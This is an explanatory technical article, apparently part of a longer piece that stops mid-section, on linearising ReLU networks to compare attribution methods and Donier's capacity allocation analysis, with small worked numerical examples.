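# Linearising deep networks: what backward propagation of relevance or capacity reveals about how inputs are used

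## What does it mean to analyse a deep network with linear algebra?

A deep neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and then applies a simple non-linear function to every entry of the result. Without the non-linear functions, the whole network would be equivalent to one matrix, whose entries would give how the output depends on each pixel or word. The non-linear functions let the network compute things that a single matrix can't, so no single matrix describes how the output depends on the input for every input.

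Linearisation replaces a network, or each of its layers, with a linear map that is either exact at one input or approximate under statistical assumptions. Once every layer is a matrix, multiplying by its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns swapped) can carry scores from the layer's outputs back to its inputs. Repeating this from the last layer to the first gives each input dimension a score.

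Two families of methods work like this. Relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides one output value among the inputs, usually to explain a single prediction, such as why a classifier labelled a photograph a cat. *Capacity allocation analysis of neural networks* (Donier, 2019) proposed a less well-known method, capacity allocation, as a way to compare architectures. It counts how many of a model's free parameters go into constraining each part of the input. The two families use similar arithmetic, but their scores mean different things.

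### Layers, gates and transposes

Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, then outputs f(z), where f is a non-linear function. We can write f(z) as g × z, where the factor g = f(z)/z is the unit's gate. Donier's second paper, *Capacity allocation through neural network layers* (2019), starts from this identity. The most common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Its gate is therefore 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. At z = 0 the ratio is undefined, but either gate value gives the right output.

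A small example network has two inputs, x = (2, 1), and two hidden units with weights p₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and p₂ = (0.8, −0.6). It has no biases, which are constants that a layer may add to its weighted sums. The output is the first hidden value minus the second, h₁ − h₂. The weighted sums are 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. Both are positive, so both gates equal 1 and the hidden layer is h = (2, 1), which matches the input only by coincidence. The output is therefore 2 − 1 = 1.

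With the weights stacked as the rows of a matrix W, the gates on the diagonal of a matrix G, and the output weights in a vector a = (1, −1), the network reads y = aᵀGWx. A network with three hidden layers reads

y = aᵀ G₃W₃ G₂W₂ G₁W₁ x.

This product is exact. Learning theorists also use it, for example in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025). The non-linearity remains in the gates, which depend on x.

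How much that matters depends on how far the input moves. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes the geometry: the gates cut the input space into flat-sided regions, and inside each region the network is a single linear map (plus a constant, if it has biases). The matrix of that map is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs; for a single output it is just one row, the gradient. Since the gates stay constant inside a region, differentiating the product leaves them where they are. The gradient is therefore the product of the transposes in reverse order, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write it out:

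gradient = W₁ᵀG₁ W₂ᵀG₂ W₃ᵀG₃ a.

To evaluate this expression from right to left, we start with the output weights, set the entries of units whose gates are shut to zero, multiply by the transposed weights to reach the layer below, and repeat until we reach the input. The small network needs only one step, which gives p₁ − p₂ = (−0.2, 1.4). The first entry is the sum of the contributions of two paths from x₁, 0.6 through h₁ and −0.8 through h₂. The matrix that carries scores from one layer back to the layer before, here WᵀG, is called the propagation matrix. Relevance rules and capacity allocation also work backward through the layers, but they use different propagation matrices.

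One further identity links the gradient to the output itself. In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient times the input returns the output exactly, a fact that *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) proves as a lemma. Here −0.2 × 2 + 1.4 × 1 = 1. The proof needs only that ReLU's gate equals its derivative, and few other functions share that property. Take the S-shaped function tanh at z = 2: its gate is 0.48 and its derivative 0.07. A backward pass with gates then accounts for the output that the network produced, while a backward pass with derivatives describes how the output would respond to a nudge. ReLU makes the two passes identical, and much confusion about what backward scores mean starts there. (Biases need one more adjustment. Sixt and colleagues fold them into the weight matrices, which amounts to giving each layer an extra input fixed at 1, and that extra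 input then takes a share of the output.)

### Four things that "the model uses this input" can mean

The phrase has at least four readings, and the small network already gives different numbers for three of them.

| Sense of "use" | Quantity | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Change in output per unit of a very small change in the input | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Contribution | Share of the output: gradient times input | −0.4 | 1.4 |
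| Removal | Fall in output when the input becomes zero | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Capacity | Number of free parameters devoted to the input | not fixed by this output | not fixed by this output |

Even in a purely linear model, the input to which the output is most sensitive may not be the one that contributes most to it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂. An extra dollar should go into the second, which returns almost ten times as much. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. The second investment therefore ranks higher by sensitivity and the first by contribution, and both rankings are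 correct.

The effect of removing an input is harder to predict, because setting it to zero is a large change and may move the network into another region. In the small network, setting x₂ to zero gives weighted sums of 1.2 and 1.6. Both gates stay open, and the output falls by 1.4, from 1 to −0.4, which matches the contribution of x₂. Setting x₁ to zero instead gives weighted sums of 0.8 and −0.6. The second gate shuts, and the output falls by 0.2 to 0.8, although x₁'s contribution of −0.4 suggests that the output would rise.

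Lowering x₁ gradually shows where the disagreement comes from. As x₁ falls from 2 to 0.75, the output rises from 1 to 1.25, consistent with the gradient of −0.2. At 0.75 the second gate shuts and the slope becomes 0.6, so the output drops to 0.8 as x₁ falls to zero. Ancona and colleagues show that the removal effect of an input equals its value times the average derivative of the output with respect to it as it is lowered to zero. For x₁ that average is 0.1, and 0.1 × 2 gives the 0.2 in the table. They also prove that the gradient-based scores they study match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly, in which case the scores all coincide. In the small network, for example, the removal effects of the two inputs add up to 1.6, but setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by only 1.

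There is more than one way to "remove" an input. One can set it to zero, but the meaning of zero is a convention, and for an image it might be a black pixel or a grey one. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the resulting map picked out the main subject only when the squares were large. One can also remove the input and then train the best possible model without it. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example of a model that averages two inputs that are always equal. The fixed function depends on both, but dropping just one of them and refitting gives equally good predictions, so by this test neither input matters.

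The same paper distinguishes a zero derivative at one point from independence everywhere, which matters in ReLU networks. When the small network's input is (−2, 1), both weighted sums are negative, so both gates are closed and the gradient is (0, 0), even though the network does use its inputs.

Capacity, the fourth sense, measures where an architecture allocates its parameters on a given kind of task, independently of any particular input or output. Donier contrasts it with methods that make sense only on individual examples. The motivating case was artificial music, where a model that learns to predict the next audio sample tends to allocate nearly all its capacity to the last few moments and little to long-range structure. A parameter counts as allocated even when its learned coefficient is zero, so in a linear model an input can have full capacity and no sensitivity. For the small network,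 the count would depend on which weights training was free to change and on how the inputs vary. The table's other rows don't require this information.

Each family of methods measures something different. Plain gradients measure sensitivity, while occlusion, which blanks out inputs and reruns the network, measures the effect of removing them. Relevance propagation is meant to measure contribution. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) states that relevance propagation shows how the inputs share the output, not how the output would respond to a perturbation. For models of physical systems, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends it more for checking which variables a model relies on than for diagnosing how unstable the system itself is. In practice, people often read a relevance map as a forecast of what would happen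 if the highlighted pixels were removed. Relevance propagation is attractive partly because it is fast. A backward pass scores all inputs at once, whereas occlusion needs a new forward pass for each input or patch, and Ancona and colleagues report that some such methods take hours for a single image.

### At one input, or on average

The results so far hold at x = (2, 1) and nearby. Because p₁ and p₂ have length one, the weighted sums 2 and 1 are also the distances from x to the two boundaries where a gate would flip, so the linear map is exact for any change shorter than 1. Real networks have far more gates, so a smaller change can flip one. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, other components also vary with the input. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, holds those components constant to obtain a nearly exact linear map,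 but this map reproduces the output only at the input it was computed for, not at nearby inputs.

Alternatively, we can give up exactness and linearise the network on average. Suppose the small network receives random inputs, spread evenly in all directions around zero. Its weight vectors are perpendicular, so the four combinations of open and shut gates are equally likely. Their gradients are (−0.2, 1.4), (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0), and the average is (−0.1, 0.7), which is not the gradient at any input. The average map gives 0.5 for x = (2, 1), half of the true output.

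In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic average a large language model's Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the last one over text positions and a thousand prompts. They do this because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with how that prompt uses the concept. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that multiplying a word's output weights by the transpose of the averaged matrix gives the internal direction that favours that word. This multiplication is a backward pass that uses an average in place of an exact product.

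Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. They show that it favours directions whose effects are both large and consistent across contexts. The same happens in the small network. The derivative with respect to x₂ is never negative, so its average, 0.7, equals its average size. The derivative with respect to x₁ changes sign between regions. Its average size is 0.4 but its average is only −0.1, because three quarters of the effect cancels. An input that the network uses in opposite ways on different occasions will therefore look nearly unused in the average Jacobian. How serious this is in language models depends on how much their Jacobians vary, and the evidence is mixed. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*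 (2026) compared single-layer Jacobians at different inputs and found that the alignment of their dominant directions reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was weaker in the middle.

Capacity allocation also averages over inputs. Donier summarises the gates by their correlations over random inputs, and admits that it takes a "leap of faith" to assume that findings about a linearised architecture apply to the real one.

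Theorists average over random weights instead. Before training, a unit's weights are usually as likely to be p as −p, so its gate is equally likely to be open or closed, whatever input it receives from the layer below. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves that the Jacobian of an untrained ReLU network stretches space with exactly the same statistics as a product of independent random matrices and independent gates that are open half the time. It follows that, with Gaussian weights, the logarithm of the squared length of a signal passing through the product has a variance of roughly five times the depth divided by the width. Fifty layers of 250 units give a variance of 1, enough to make gradients differ by sizeable factors from one random draw to the next. The *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite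 Width* (2023) state the equivalence for the network's values too, but only for a single input. Two neighbouring inputs have most gates in the same state, so the gates for one are not independent of the gates for the other. Training then changes the weights so that gates are no longer equally likely to be open or closed.

The evidence must therefore show whether scores from a backward chain of matrices predict what happens when someone changes an input or an activation inside the network. Where the predictions fail, it should also show whether the cause is the linearisation itself or the mistake of treating a score for one sense of "use" as a measure of another.

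## What does it mean for a linear model to allocate capacity to an input?

Donier computes capacity from one matrix, which combines how the model's coefficients depend on its trainable parameters with how the inputs vary together. The derivation covers only linear models, including deep networks with their non-linear functions removed. The layers of such a network still limit which coefficients it can reach.

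### From training to constraints

A linear model predicts aᵀx, where x holds n inputs and a holds their n coefficients. The coefficients are not always free. They depend on p parameters w, and the architecture determines how; in a convolutional network, for example, a few weights set many coefficients. Let a* be the coefficients of the best possible linear prediction. If training minimises the average squared error of the prediction, the part of that error that better coefficients could remove is

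L = (a − a*)ᵀ Σ (a − a*).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, whose entries give the variance of each input and how each pair of inputs varies together. We write e = a − a* for the coefficient error.

At a minimum, the derivative of L with respect to every parameter is zero. Let B be the matrix of derivatives of the coefficients with respect to the parameters, so that each column describes how the coefficients move when one parameter moves. Setting the derivatives of L to zero gives

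Mᵀe = 0, where M = ΣB.

Each column of M gives a linear equation that the error e must satisfy. With n independent equations, the only solution is e = 0, so the model is perfect. With fewer, the error can be nonzero, and M determines which directions it can lie in.

Some of the equations may be redundant. If the coefficients are w₁w₂ times a fixed vector, for example, the two columns of B are parallel, and two parameters impose only one constraint. The number of independent columns of M, κ, is the model's total capacity, or its number of effective parameters. Only the space that the columns span matters, so Donier replaces M with a matrix K, whose κ columns span the same space but are mutually perpendicular and have length one. The condition becomes Kᵀe = 0.

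Theorists use a similar count for non-linear networks. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) studies the functional dimension, the largest number of independent directions in which small parameter changes can move a network's outputs on a finite set of inputs. It proves that every deep ReLU architecture of width at least two attains the value expected after allowing for trivial symmetries, such as scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down.

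### Dividing the constraints among inputs

To measure how much of the total falls on one part of the input space, take a matrix S whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length one that span that part. Its capacity is

κ(S) = ‖KᵀS‖²,

the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared entries of KᵀS. For a single input i, S is a vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the capacity is the sum of squares along row i of K. This is also the i-th diagonal entry of KKᵀ, the matrix that projects vectors perpendicularly onto the space of constraints. Projection can't lengthen a vector, so the capacity of one input lies between 0 and 1.

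Each column s of S contributes ‖Kᵀs‖² to the sum of squares, so the capacity of two perpendicular subspaces together is the sum of their capacities. For the entire input space, S is the identity matrix and the capacity is ‖K‖², which equals κ because K has κ columns of length one. The capacities of the n inputs therefore total κ, the number of effective parameters. Rotating the columns of K or S within the space they span doesn't change the Frobenius norm, so capacity doesn't depend on the choice of basis. One can also divide capacity among frequencies or principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which the inputs vary.

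### One parameter and two inputs

Suppose a model has a single parameter w and coefficients w × (0.6, 0.8). If its two inputs are independent and have variance 1, Σ is the identity and M is (0.6, 0.8), which already has length one. The first input receives a capacity of 0.36 and the second 0.64.

The constraint here is 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ = 0. If the best coefficients are (1, 0), the loss is lowest at w = 0.6, which gives fitted coefficients of (0.36, 0.48) and errors of (−0.64, 0.48). These errors satisfy the constraint. The second input has no effect in the true relationship, but it has the larger capacity and gets the larger fitted coefficient.

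Correlation between the inputs changes how capacity is split. If the correlation is 0.5, M becomes (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8) = (1.0, 1.1). Dividing the squares by their sum, 2.21, gives capacities of about 0.45 and 0.55. The split is more even because each input now partly stands in for the other. At a correlation of −0.75, M is (0, 0.35) and the second input receives all the capacity, although w still multiplies both inputs. Training then recovers the second coefficient exactly, whatever its true value, and all the error is in the first.

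Capacity also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are again independent, but we measure the first in units half as large, so its values double and its coefficient halves to 0.3w. The predictions stay the same, but M becomes (4 × 0.3, 0.8) = (1.2, 0.8), and the first input's capacity rises from 0.36 to 0.69. Comparing capacities therefore makes sense only for inputs on a common scale, such as successive samples of one audio signal.

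### What capacity implies about errors

The constraints rule out errors in κ directions and leave n − κ directions open. If an input has capacity 1, its axis lies entirely within the constraint space, so its coefficient is exact. For inputs with less capacity, Donier needs a symmetry assumption: the components of the error along the open directions average zero, are uncorrelated and have the same variance σ². The expected squared error within a subspace of dimension d is then

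σ² × (d − κ(S)),

or σ² times one minus the capacity for a single input. The formula follows because the squared lengths of a vector's projections onto the constraint space and onto the open directions add up to its own squared length.

The two-input example has only one open direction, so the rule holds for its errors without any averaging. When the inputs are independent, the squared errors are 0.41 and 0.23, or 64% and 36% of their total. Each share is exactly one minus that input's capacity.

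With more open directions, the assumption matters. A given architecture trained on a given task has one particular error, not a symmetric distribution of errors, and Donier interprets the average as taken over different model spaces. Many true coefficients are also close to zero in practice, so a model can get them nearly right with no capacity. Donier therefore treats the formula as a statistical upper bound. It doesn't limit the error on any individual input, because the remaining error need not be spread evenly.

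### Leverage and degrees of freedom

Statisticians have long used the diagonal of a projection matrix to find influential data points. In least-squares regression, this matrix is called the "hat matrix", and multiplying the observed values by it gives the fitted values. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, read its diagonal entries as leverages, which measure how far the fitted value at a point moves when the observed value there moves by one unit. Leverages lie between 0 and 1, add up to the number of parameters and don't depend on the observed values. The fit passes exactly through any point with leverage 1, and Hoaglin and Welsch write that the model in effect "dedicates a parameter" to it. The variance of the residual at a point is the noise variance times one minus the leverage. This has the same form as Donier's bound but a firmer basis, since the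 randomness comes from noise in the observations.

Capacity equals leverage exactly when the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the coefficients are linear in the parameters. Training then amounts to a regression with the inputs as data points and the true coefficients as observed values. In the two-input example, KKᵀ has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and multiplying it by the true coefficients (1, 0) gives the fitted coefficients (0.36, 0.48). The first input's capacity of 0.36 is the amount its fitted coefficient changes when its true coefficient changes by 1.

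This equality no longer holds when the inputs are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the fitted coefficients respond to their own true values by 0.41 and 0.59, whereas the capacities are 0.45 and 0.55. The responses still total 1, but at a correlation of −0.9 they are about −0.53 and 1.53, which are hard to read as shares of a parameter. Capacities always stay between 0 and 1 but, unlike the responses, they depend on how the inputs are scaled.

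Leverage is a related score for the columns of a data table, which are its inputs. *CUR from a Sparse Optimization Viewpoint* (2010) describes a method that summarises a table with a few of its actual columns, drawn at random with probabilities proportional to their leverage on the top k principal components. Before normalisation, these leverages equal the columns' capacities in a linear model whose coefficients must be combinations of those k components. They are equal because Σ only rescales each component, so K spans the same space as the components.

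Donier uses "degrees of freedom" for n − κ, the number of open directions. Statisticians call this the residual degrees of freedom, and κ corresponds to the model's degrees of freedom. In ordinary linear regression, the model's degrees of freedom count its free parameters and also measure how far the fit to the training data overstates accuracy on new data. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013) show in *Effective Degrees of Freedom* that these two quantities can differ. One of their examples has two observations and fits whichever of two one-parameter models comes closer. The selected model has a capacity of 1. But when both true values are 10,000 times the size of the noise, tiny fluctuations determine which model is selected, and the effective degrees of freedom are about 5,630 in simulation.

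Janson and colleagues prove that something similar can happen with any closed set of models that is not convex, meaning that a mixture of two models in the set may fall outside it. The coefficients that a deep linear network with few channels can reach form such a set. Capacity counts constraints around one optimum, so it doesn't measure the tendency to overfit.

### Experiments on dilated and recurrent models

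Donier tested the method on synthetic signals, using models that predict the next sample of a Gaussian process from the samples before it. The samples of such a process are jointly normal, so the best prediction is linear. The covariance is known, so Donier could compute the loss exactly instead of estimating it from data.

The first architecture is a linear version of WaveNet, a network that generates audio one sample at a time. It has six layers, each combining two values. The gap between the two values doubles with each layer, from 1 to 32, so the output depends on the last 64 samples. Donier varied the number of channels (the parallel values each layer passes on) from 1 to 256.

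Six binary digits specify the position of each input, and its coefficient is a product of six small matrices, with each digit selecting one of the two matrices in a layer. An array with this structure is called a tensor train. With one channel, the model has 12 weights but only 7 effective parameters, because doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of another leaves the coefficients unchanged. The dimension formula in *Second-order optimization for tensors with fixed tensor-train rank* (2020) gives 7, 20, 48 and 64 effective parameters for 1, 2, 4 and 8 channels. Capacity cannot exceed 64, although at eight channels the four middle layers alone contain 512 weights.

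The loss fell roughly as a power of the number of channels, then levelled off at the value for a model with one free parameter per input. It levelled off a little after capacity first reached 64. Donier attributes this delay to numerical error, since the optimiser worked better with surplus parameters. Finite precision also makes the constraints harder to count. Their number equals the number of non-zero eigenvalues of MMᵀ, but numerical noise makes none of them exactly zero, so counting them requires choosing a threshold.

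With fewer than eight channels, the most recent inputs receive capacity first, and distant inputs gain it only once the recent ones have capacity close to 1. Donier explains this by saying that inputs with large true coefficients receive more capacity, and in this task the recent samples have the largest ones. The true coefficients influence the allocation only by moving the optimum, which is consistent with a remark in Donier's second paper that the allocation at a given optimum does not depend on the true model. In the two-input example, B is the same for every value of w, so the true coefficients have no effect on it, whereas in a stack of layers the coefficients are products of weights and B depends on the optimum that training reaches.

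#### Capacity by layer

To divide capacity among layers, Donier defines conditional capacity as the capacity of two sets of constraints together minus the capacity of one of them. Suppose the two-input model has independent inputs and we add a second parameter v, so that its coefficients become w × (0.6, 0.8) + v × (1, 0).

| Constraints from | Capacity of x₁ | Capacity of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w alone | 0.36 | 0.64 |
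| v alone | 1 | 0 |
| w and v together | 1 | 1 |
| w, given v | 0 | 1 |
| v, given w | 0.64 | 0.36 |

The separate capacities don't add up to the joint ones, because the two constraints are not perpendicular. Given w, the parameter v adds capacity to x₂ even though it doesn't multiply x₂. Because v can correct the first coefficient, training can set w to suit the second. Conditional capacities do add up to the joint ones, but each parameter's share depends on the order in which we count the parameters.

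Donier applied this to the four-channel model, adding layers from the bottom up and then from the top down. The lowest layers, next to the input, supplied most of the capacity for recent samples, and the highest layers most of the capacity for distant ones. Holding all the other layers constant gave a similar result, with capacity peaking sharply at the recent past for low layers and spreading more evenly for high ones.

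The capacity each layer adds once all the others are in place was lower, and close to zero for some layers. The network may still need those layers. The bottom layer of the four-channel model has eight weights, and if we fix them at random, changing the layer above can almost always restore the same coefficients. Donier conjectures that all redundant parameters can be fixed at random in this way before training without affecting the best model.

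#### Comparing architectures

The recurrent model has a single layer in which each channel carries a signal forward, multiplying it by the channel's own learned rate at every step. The coefficient of an input k steps back is a sum over channels of a constant times the channel's rate to the power k. A few recent inputs again had capacity 1, and beyond them capacity fell as a power of distance.

This model never reached full capacity, even with 256 channels. Each channel has three weights, two of which matter only through their product, so c channels have at most 2c effective parameters. In exact arithmetic, enough channels with different rates would constrain every input. The obstacle is probably limited numerical precision, because channels with similar rates produce almost the same coefficients and their constraints become impossible to tell apart.

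Donier also compared two ways of ordering the same dilated layers. WaveNet repeats a whole block of gaps (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128), while the alternative uses each gap three times before moving to the next. With four channels and equal numbers of parameters, the WaveNet order had more total capacity but devoted most of it to recent samples, while the alternative had less but put more of it on the distant past. Someone designing a music model could not see this difference from the prediction loss alone. However, Donier measured it only in linear models of synthetic signals.

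The allocation of capacity also depends on the number of signals at each time step. When the input consisted of 16 independent signals instead of one, each time step could take up to 16 units of capacity, and recent steps kept gaining capacity long after a single signal would have reached its limit. The allocation depended mainly on the ratio of parameters to signals.

Over many runs of the four-channel model from random starting weights, the average squared errors roughly followed the bound, one minus capacity, and did so more closely along the principal components than along individual inputs. Donier scaled both curves to sum to 1, so the comparison tests how the errors are distributed but not how large they are. The bound also varied much less between runs than the errors did, so it is convenient for describing an architecture but does not precisely predict the errors in any one run.

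### Freedom to fit is not size of effect

A two-input model with one free parameter per input has coefficients (w₁, w₂), so B is the identity and M equals Σ. Unless one input is an exact multiple of the other, the two constraints span the whole space and both inputs have capacity 1. If the true relationship is y = 3x₁, training finds the coefficients (3, 0). The second input still has full capacity, but its sensitivity, its contribution and the effect of removing it are all zero.

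An input can also influence the output without having any capacity. Suppose the inputs are independent and the coefficients are (5, w), where training can change only w. B is then (0, 1), so the first input has no capacity, although raising it by one unit raises the output by five. Capacity measures the freedom to fit a dependence on an input, so a ranking of inputs by capacity need not resemble a ranking by influence.

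The same limit applies to every dilated model that reaches full capacity, since each input scores 1 whatever the signal. Capacity can distinguish between inputs only when a model has too few effective parameters to fit every dependence. Donier expects this to be common with real data, where describing the effect of even one input may take many non-linear functions. However, propagating capacity back through non-linear layers requires further assumptions.

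A count of parameters' independent effects can also stay the same while a model loses what it learned. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, enlarged a transformer from 253 million to 857 million parameters by adding 36 blocks, each behind a multiplier that starts at zero. While the multipliers were zero, the 604 million new parameters added only 36 independent directions in which the outputs could change. After Lok trained the model on new kinds of text, its perplexity on the original text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 28 to 481, but the 36 directions remained independent. Lok explains this with a linear model. The derivative of aᵀx with respect to a is x for every value of a, so its rank does not depend on whether the coefficients are right.

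## How does capacity pass backward through non-linear layers, and what must be assumed?

When training changes only the output weights of a network, the output is a linear function of the last hidden layer's values, or features. The linear method then gives each feature a capacity, but it doesn't divide that capacity among the inputs, because the features depend on them non-linearly. In the first paper, Donier solved this only for features that each depend on a single input, such as x₁, x₁² and x₁³. An input's capacity is then the sum of its features' capacities, and it can exceed 1. A network layer mixes its inputs, so this solution doesn't apply. The second paper rewrites the layer so that the linear method works again, then looks for assumptions that make the answer simple.

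### Moving the gates into the input

A hidden unit with weight vector pⱼ has the value gⱼ × (pⱼ·x). Donier attaches the gate to the input instead of the unit, which gives pⱼ·(gⱼx). Each unit now has its own copy of the input, multiplied by its own gate. In the example network, the two copies together form the enlarged input

u = (g₁x₁, g₁x₂, g₂x₁, g₂x₂).

With output weights a₁ and a₂, the output is a linear function of u with coefficients (0.6a₁, 0.8a₁, 0.8a₂, −0.6a₂). For n inputs and m units, u has m blocks of n entries. If Q is the matrix whose column j holds pⱼ in block j and zeros elsewhere, the coefficients of u are Qa.

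So far everything is exact. The first two assumptions enter when we work out which constraints training imposes: training minimises the average squared error, and it changes only the output weights. Squared error makes the removable part of the loss quadratic in the coefficient error e = Qa − Qa*:

L = eᵀCe,

where C contains the average products of the entries of u. (C is a covariance matrix in a loose sense, since gated inputs need not average zero.) Because the hidden weights stay fixed, each input always produces the same gates, and C doesn't change as training adjusts a. Setting the derivatives of L to zero gives

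Mᵀe = 0, where M = CQB.

Here B holds the derivatives of a with respect to the trainable parameters. This is the linear result with C in place of Σ and QB in place of B. The target a* belongs to the best network of this form. Donier can use it in place of the true relationship, which may not be linear in u, because the capacity allocation at a given optimum doesn't depend on the target.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, factor out the gates of all layers at once. They write the output as a sum over every path that runs from an input through one unit per layer to the output. Each path contributes its input times the gates along it, multiplied by the product of its weights. This is also exact, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A network they trained on handwritten digits, with 784 pixels and four hidden layers of 128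 units, has about 210 billion paths, so the enlarged input is too large to use without a shortcut.

### The coupling number

C consists of m × m blocks, and the block for units i and j is the average of gᵢgⱼxxᵀ. Suppose for the moment that the gates are independent of the inputs they multiply. Every block is then a multiple of the ordinary covariance matrix Σ. With two units, and leaving out an overall factor that doesn't affect capacity,

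C = [ Σ  νΣ ; νΣ  Σ ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. The coupling number ν is the average product of two different units' gates divided by the average square of one gate. It measures how far the copies of the input move together.

With linear activations all gates equal 1, so ν = 1 and u repeats x. A ReLU gate is open half the time if the weighted sums are symmetric around zero. Two independent gates are both open a quarter of the time, so ν = ¼ ÷ ½ = ½. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, falls between the linear and ReLU cases, with ν about 0.6 for a slope of 0.1. The absolute value has gates of 1 and −1, whose products cancel on average, so ν = 0.

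Donier's extreme case is the pseudo-random activation, which assigns each possible weighted sum a fixed gate drawn at random, with mean zero and no correlation between any two draws. The same input always produces the same output, but two slightly different inputs get unrelated gates. Two units with different weight vectors almost never have the same weighted sum, so their gates are uncorrelated and ν = 0. No practical network uses such a function, but it represents a layer so non-linear that each unit's copy of the input behaves like a separate signal.

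ReLU's coupling number is ½ only if the weighted sums are independent. For Gaussian inputs, *Learning Distributions Generated by One-Layer ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the probability that two units are both active as (π − θ)/2π, where θ is the angle between their weight vectors. The coupling number is therefore 1 − θ/π, which is ½ for perpendicular vectors, ⅔ for vectors 60 degrees apart, and close to 1 for units with nearly the same weights. A layer with more units than inputs can't have all its weight vectors perpendicular, so its coupling numbers vary from pair to pair. A pseudo-random activation would give all these pairs a coupling number of 0, even units with nearly the same weights.

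### The squared-weight rule

Two further assumptions make C a multiple of the identity matrix. If the inputs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), each diagonal block is a multiple of the identity, though uncorrelated inputs with equal variances are enough for this step. If the gates are pseudo-random, the other blocks are zero. The constraints in M then span the same space as the columns of QB.

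Let H be a matrix whose columns are orthonormal and span the same space as the columns of B. The capacity of feature j is the sum of the squared entries in row j of H. The last assumption is that every weight vector pⱼ has length one, so each column of Q does too. The columns of Q are also perpendicular because their non-zero entries lie in different blocks, so the weight vectors need not be perpendicular to each other. The columns of QH are therefore orthonormal, and QH can serve as the constraint matrix K for the enlarged input.

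In QH, the row for input i in block j is pᵢⱼ times row j of H, where pᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to unit j. Its squares add up to pᵢⱼ² times the capacity of feature j. Donier defines the capacity of input i as the sum of these amounts over all blocks, which gives

capacity(inputs) = D × capacity(features),

where D contains the squared weights pᵢⱼ². In the example network, D has rows (0.36, 0.64) and (0.64, 0.36). A feature passes its capacity to its inputs in proportion to their squared weights. Some relevance rules use the same matrix, though they divide up a different quantity.

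Each column of D sums to 1, so the total capacity stays the same. If the weight vectors don't have length 1, we divide each column of squared weights by its sum. The feature capacities must then be for features rescaled in the same way, because capacity depends on units.

The rows of D do not have to add up to 1. If a layer turns two inputs into ten features and training can set all ten output weights freely, ten units of capacity flow back and the inputs receive five each on average. A capacity of 1 therefore no longer means, as it does in a linear model, that the model has fitted an input's effect exactly.

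Correlated inputs break the rule even when the gates are pseudo-random. Suppose the example's inputs have a correlation of 0.5 and the only constraint involves h₁. The capacities are then 0.45 and 0.55, as in the linear model with one parameter, whereas D would give 0.36 and 0.64. With several constraints, the columns of M generally aren't perpendicular either, and the inputs' capacities depend on how the constraints combine the features as well as on each feature's own capacity.

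### Several layers

The features of one layer are the inputs of the next. Pseudo-random gates remove any correlation between features, and weight vectors of length one keep their variances equal. If the network's inputs meet the conditions, every later layer's inputs therefore meet them too, and the rule applies at each layer in turn:

capacity(inputs) = D₁D₂…D_L × capacity(last features).

Donier calls this product the capacity network, a linear network that runs backward from the last hidden layer to the input and has the same connections as the original.

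Squaring the weights before multiplying the matrices gives a different result from squaring them afterward. Suppose we stack two copies of the example's hidden layer. Its weight matrix is a reflection, so with linear activations the second copy undoes the first, and one unit of capacity on the top layer's first feature returns entirely to x₁. With pseudo-random activations, that capacity splits into (0.36, 0.64) at the middle layer and (0.54, 0.46) at the input. In the second case, capacity can only spread, because squared weights are never negative and can't cancel.

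Donier also derives the rule for a layer that adds a small non-linear term to its input, x + √ε f(z), where z contains the weighted sums. A fraction 1/(1 + ε) of each feature's capacity passes directly to the input in the same position, and D distributes the rest. *Scaling up deep neural networks* (2019) builds on capacity propagation to analyse how weights should scale with depth.

### One network, three activations

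The choice of activation can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the example network has one trainable parameter, which multiplies the output direction (1, −1). It then has one unit of capacity, half on each feature. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, Donier's formulas give a constraint M with the two blocks p₁ − νp₂ and νp₁ − p₂ for any coupling number ν. Each input's capacity is the sum of its two squared entries, divided by the sum of all the squared entries.

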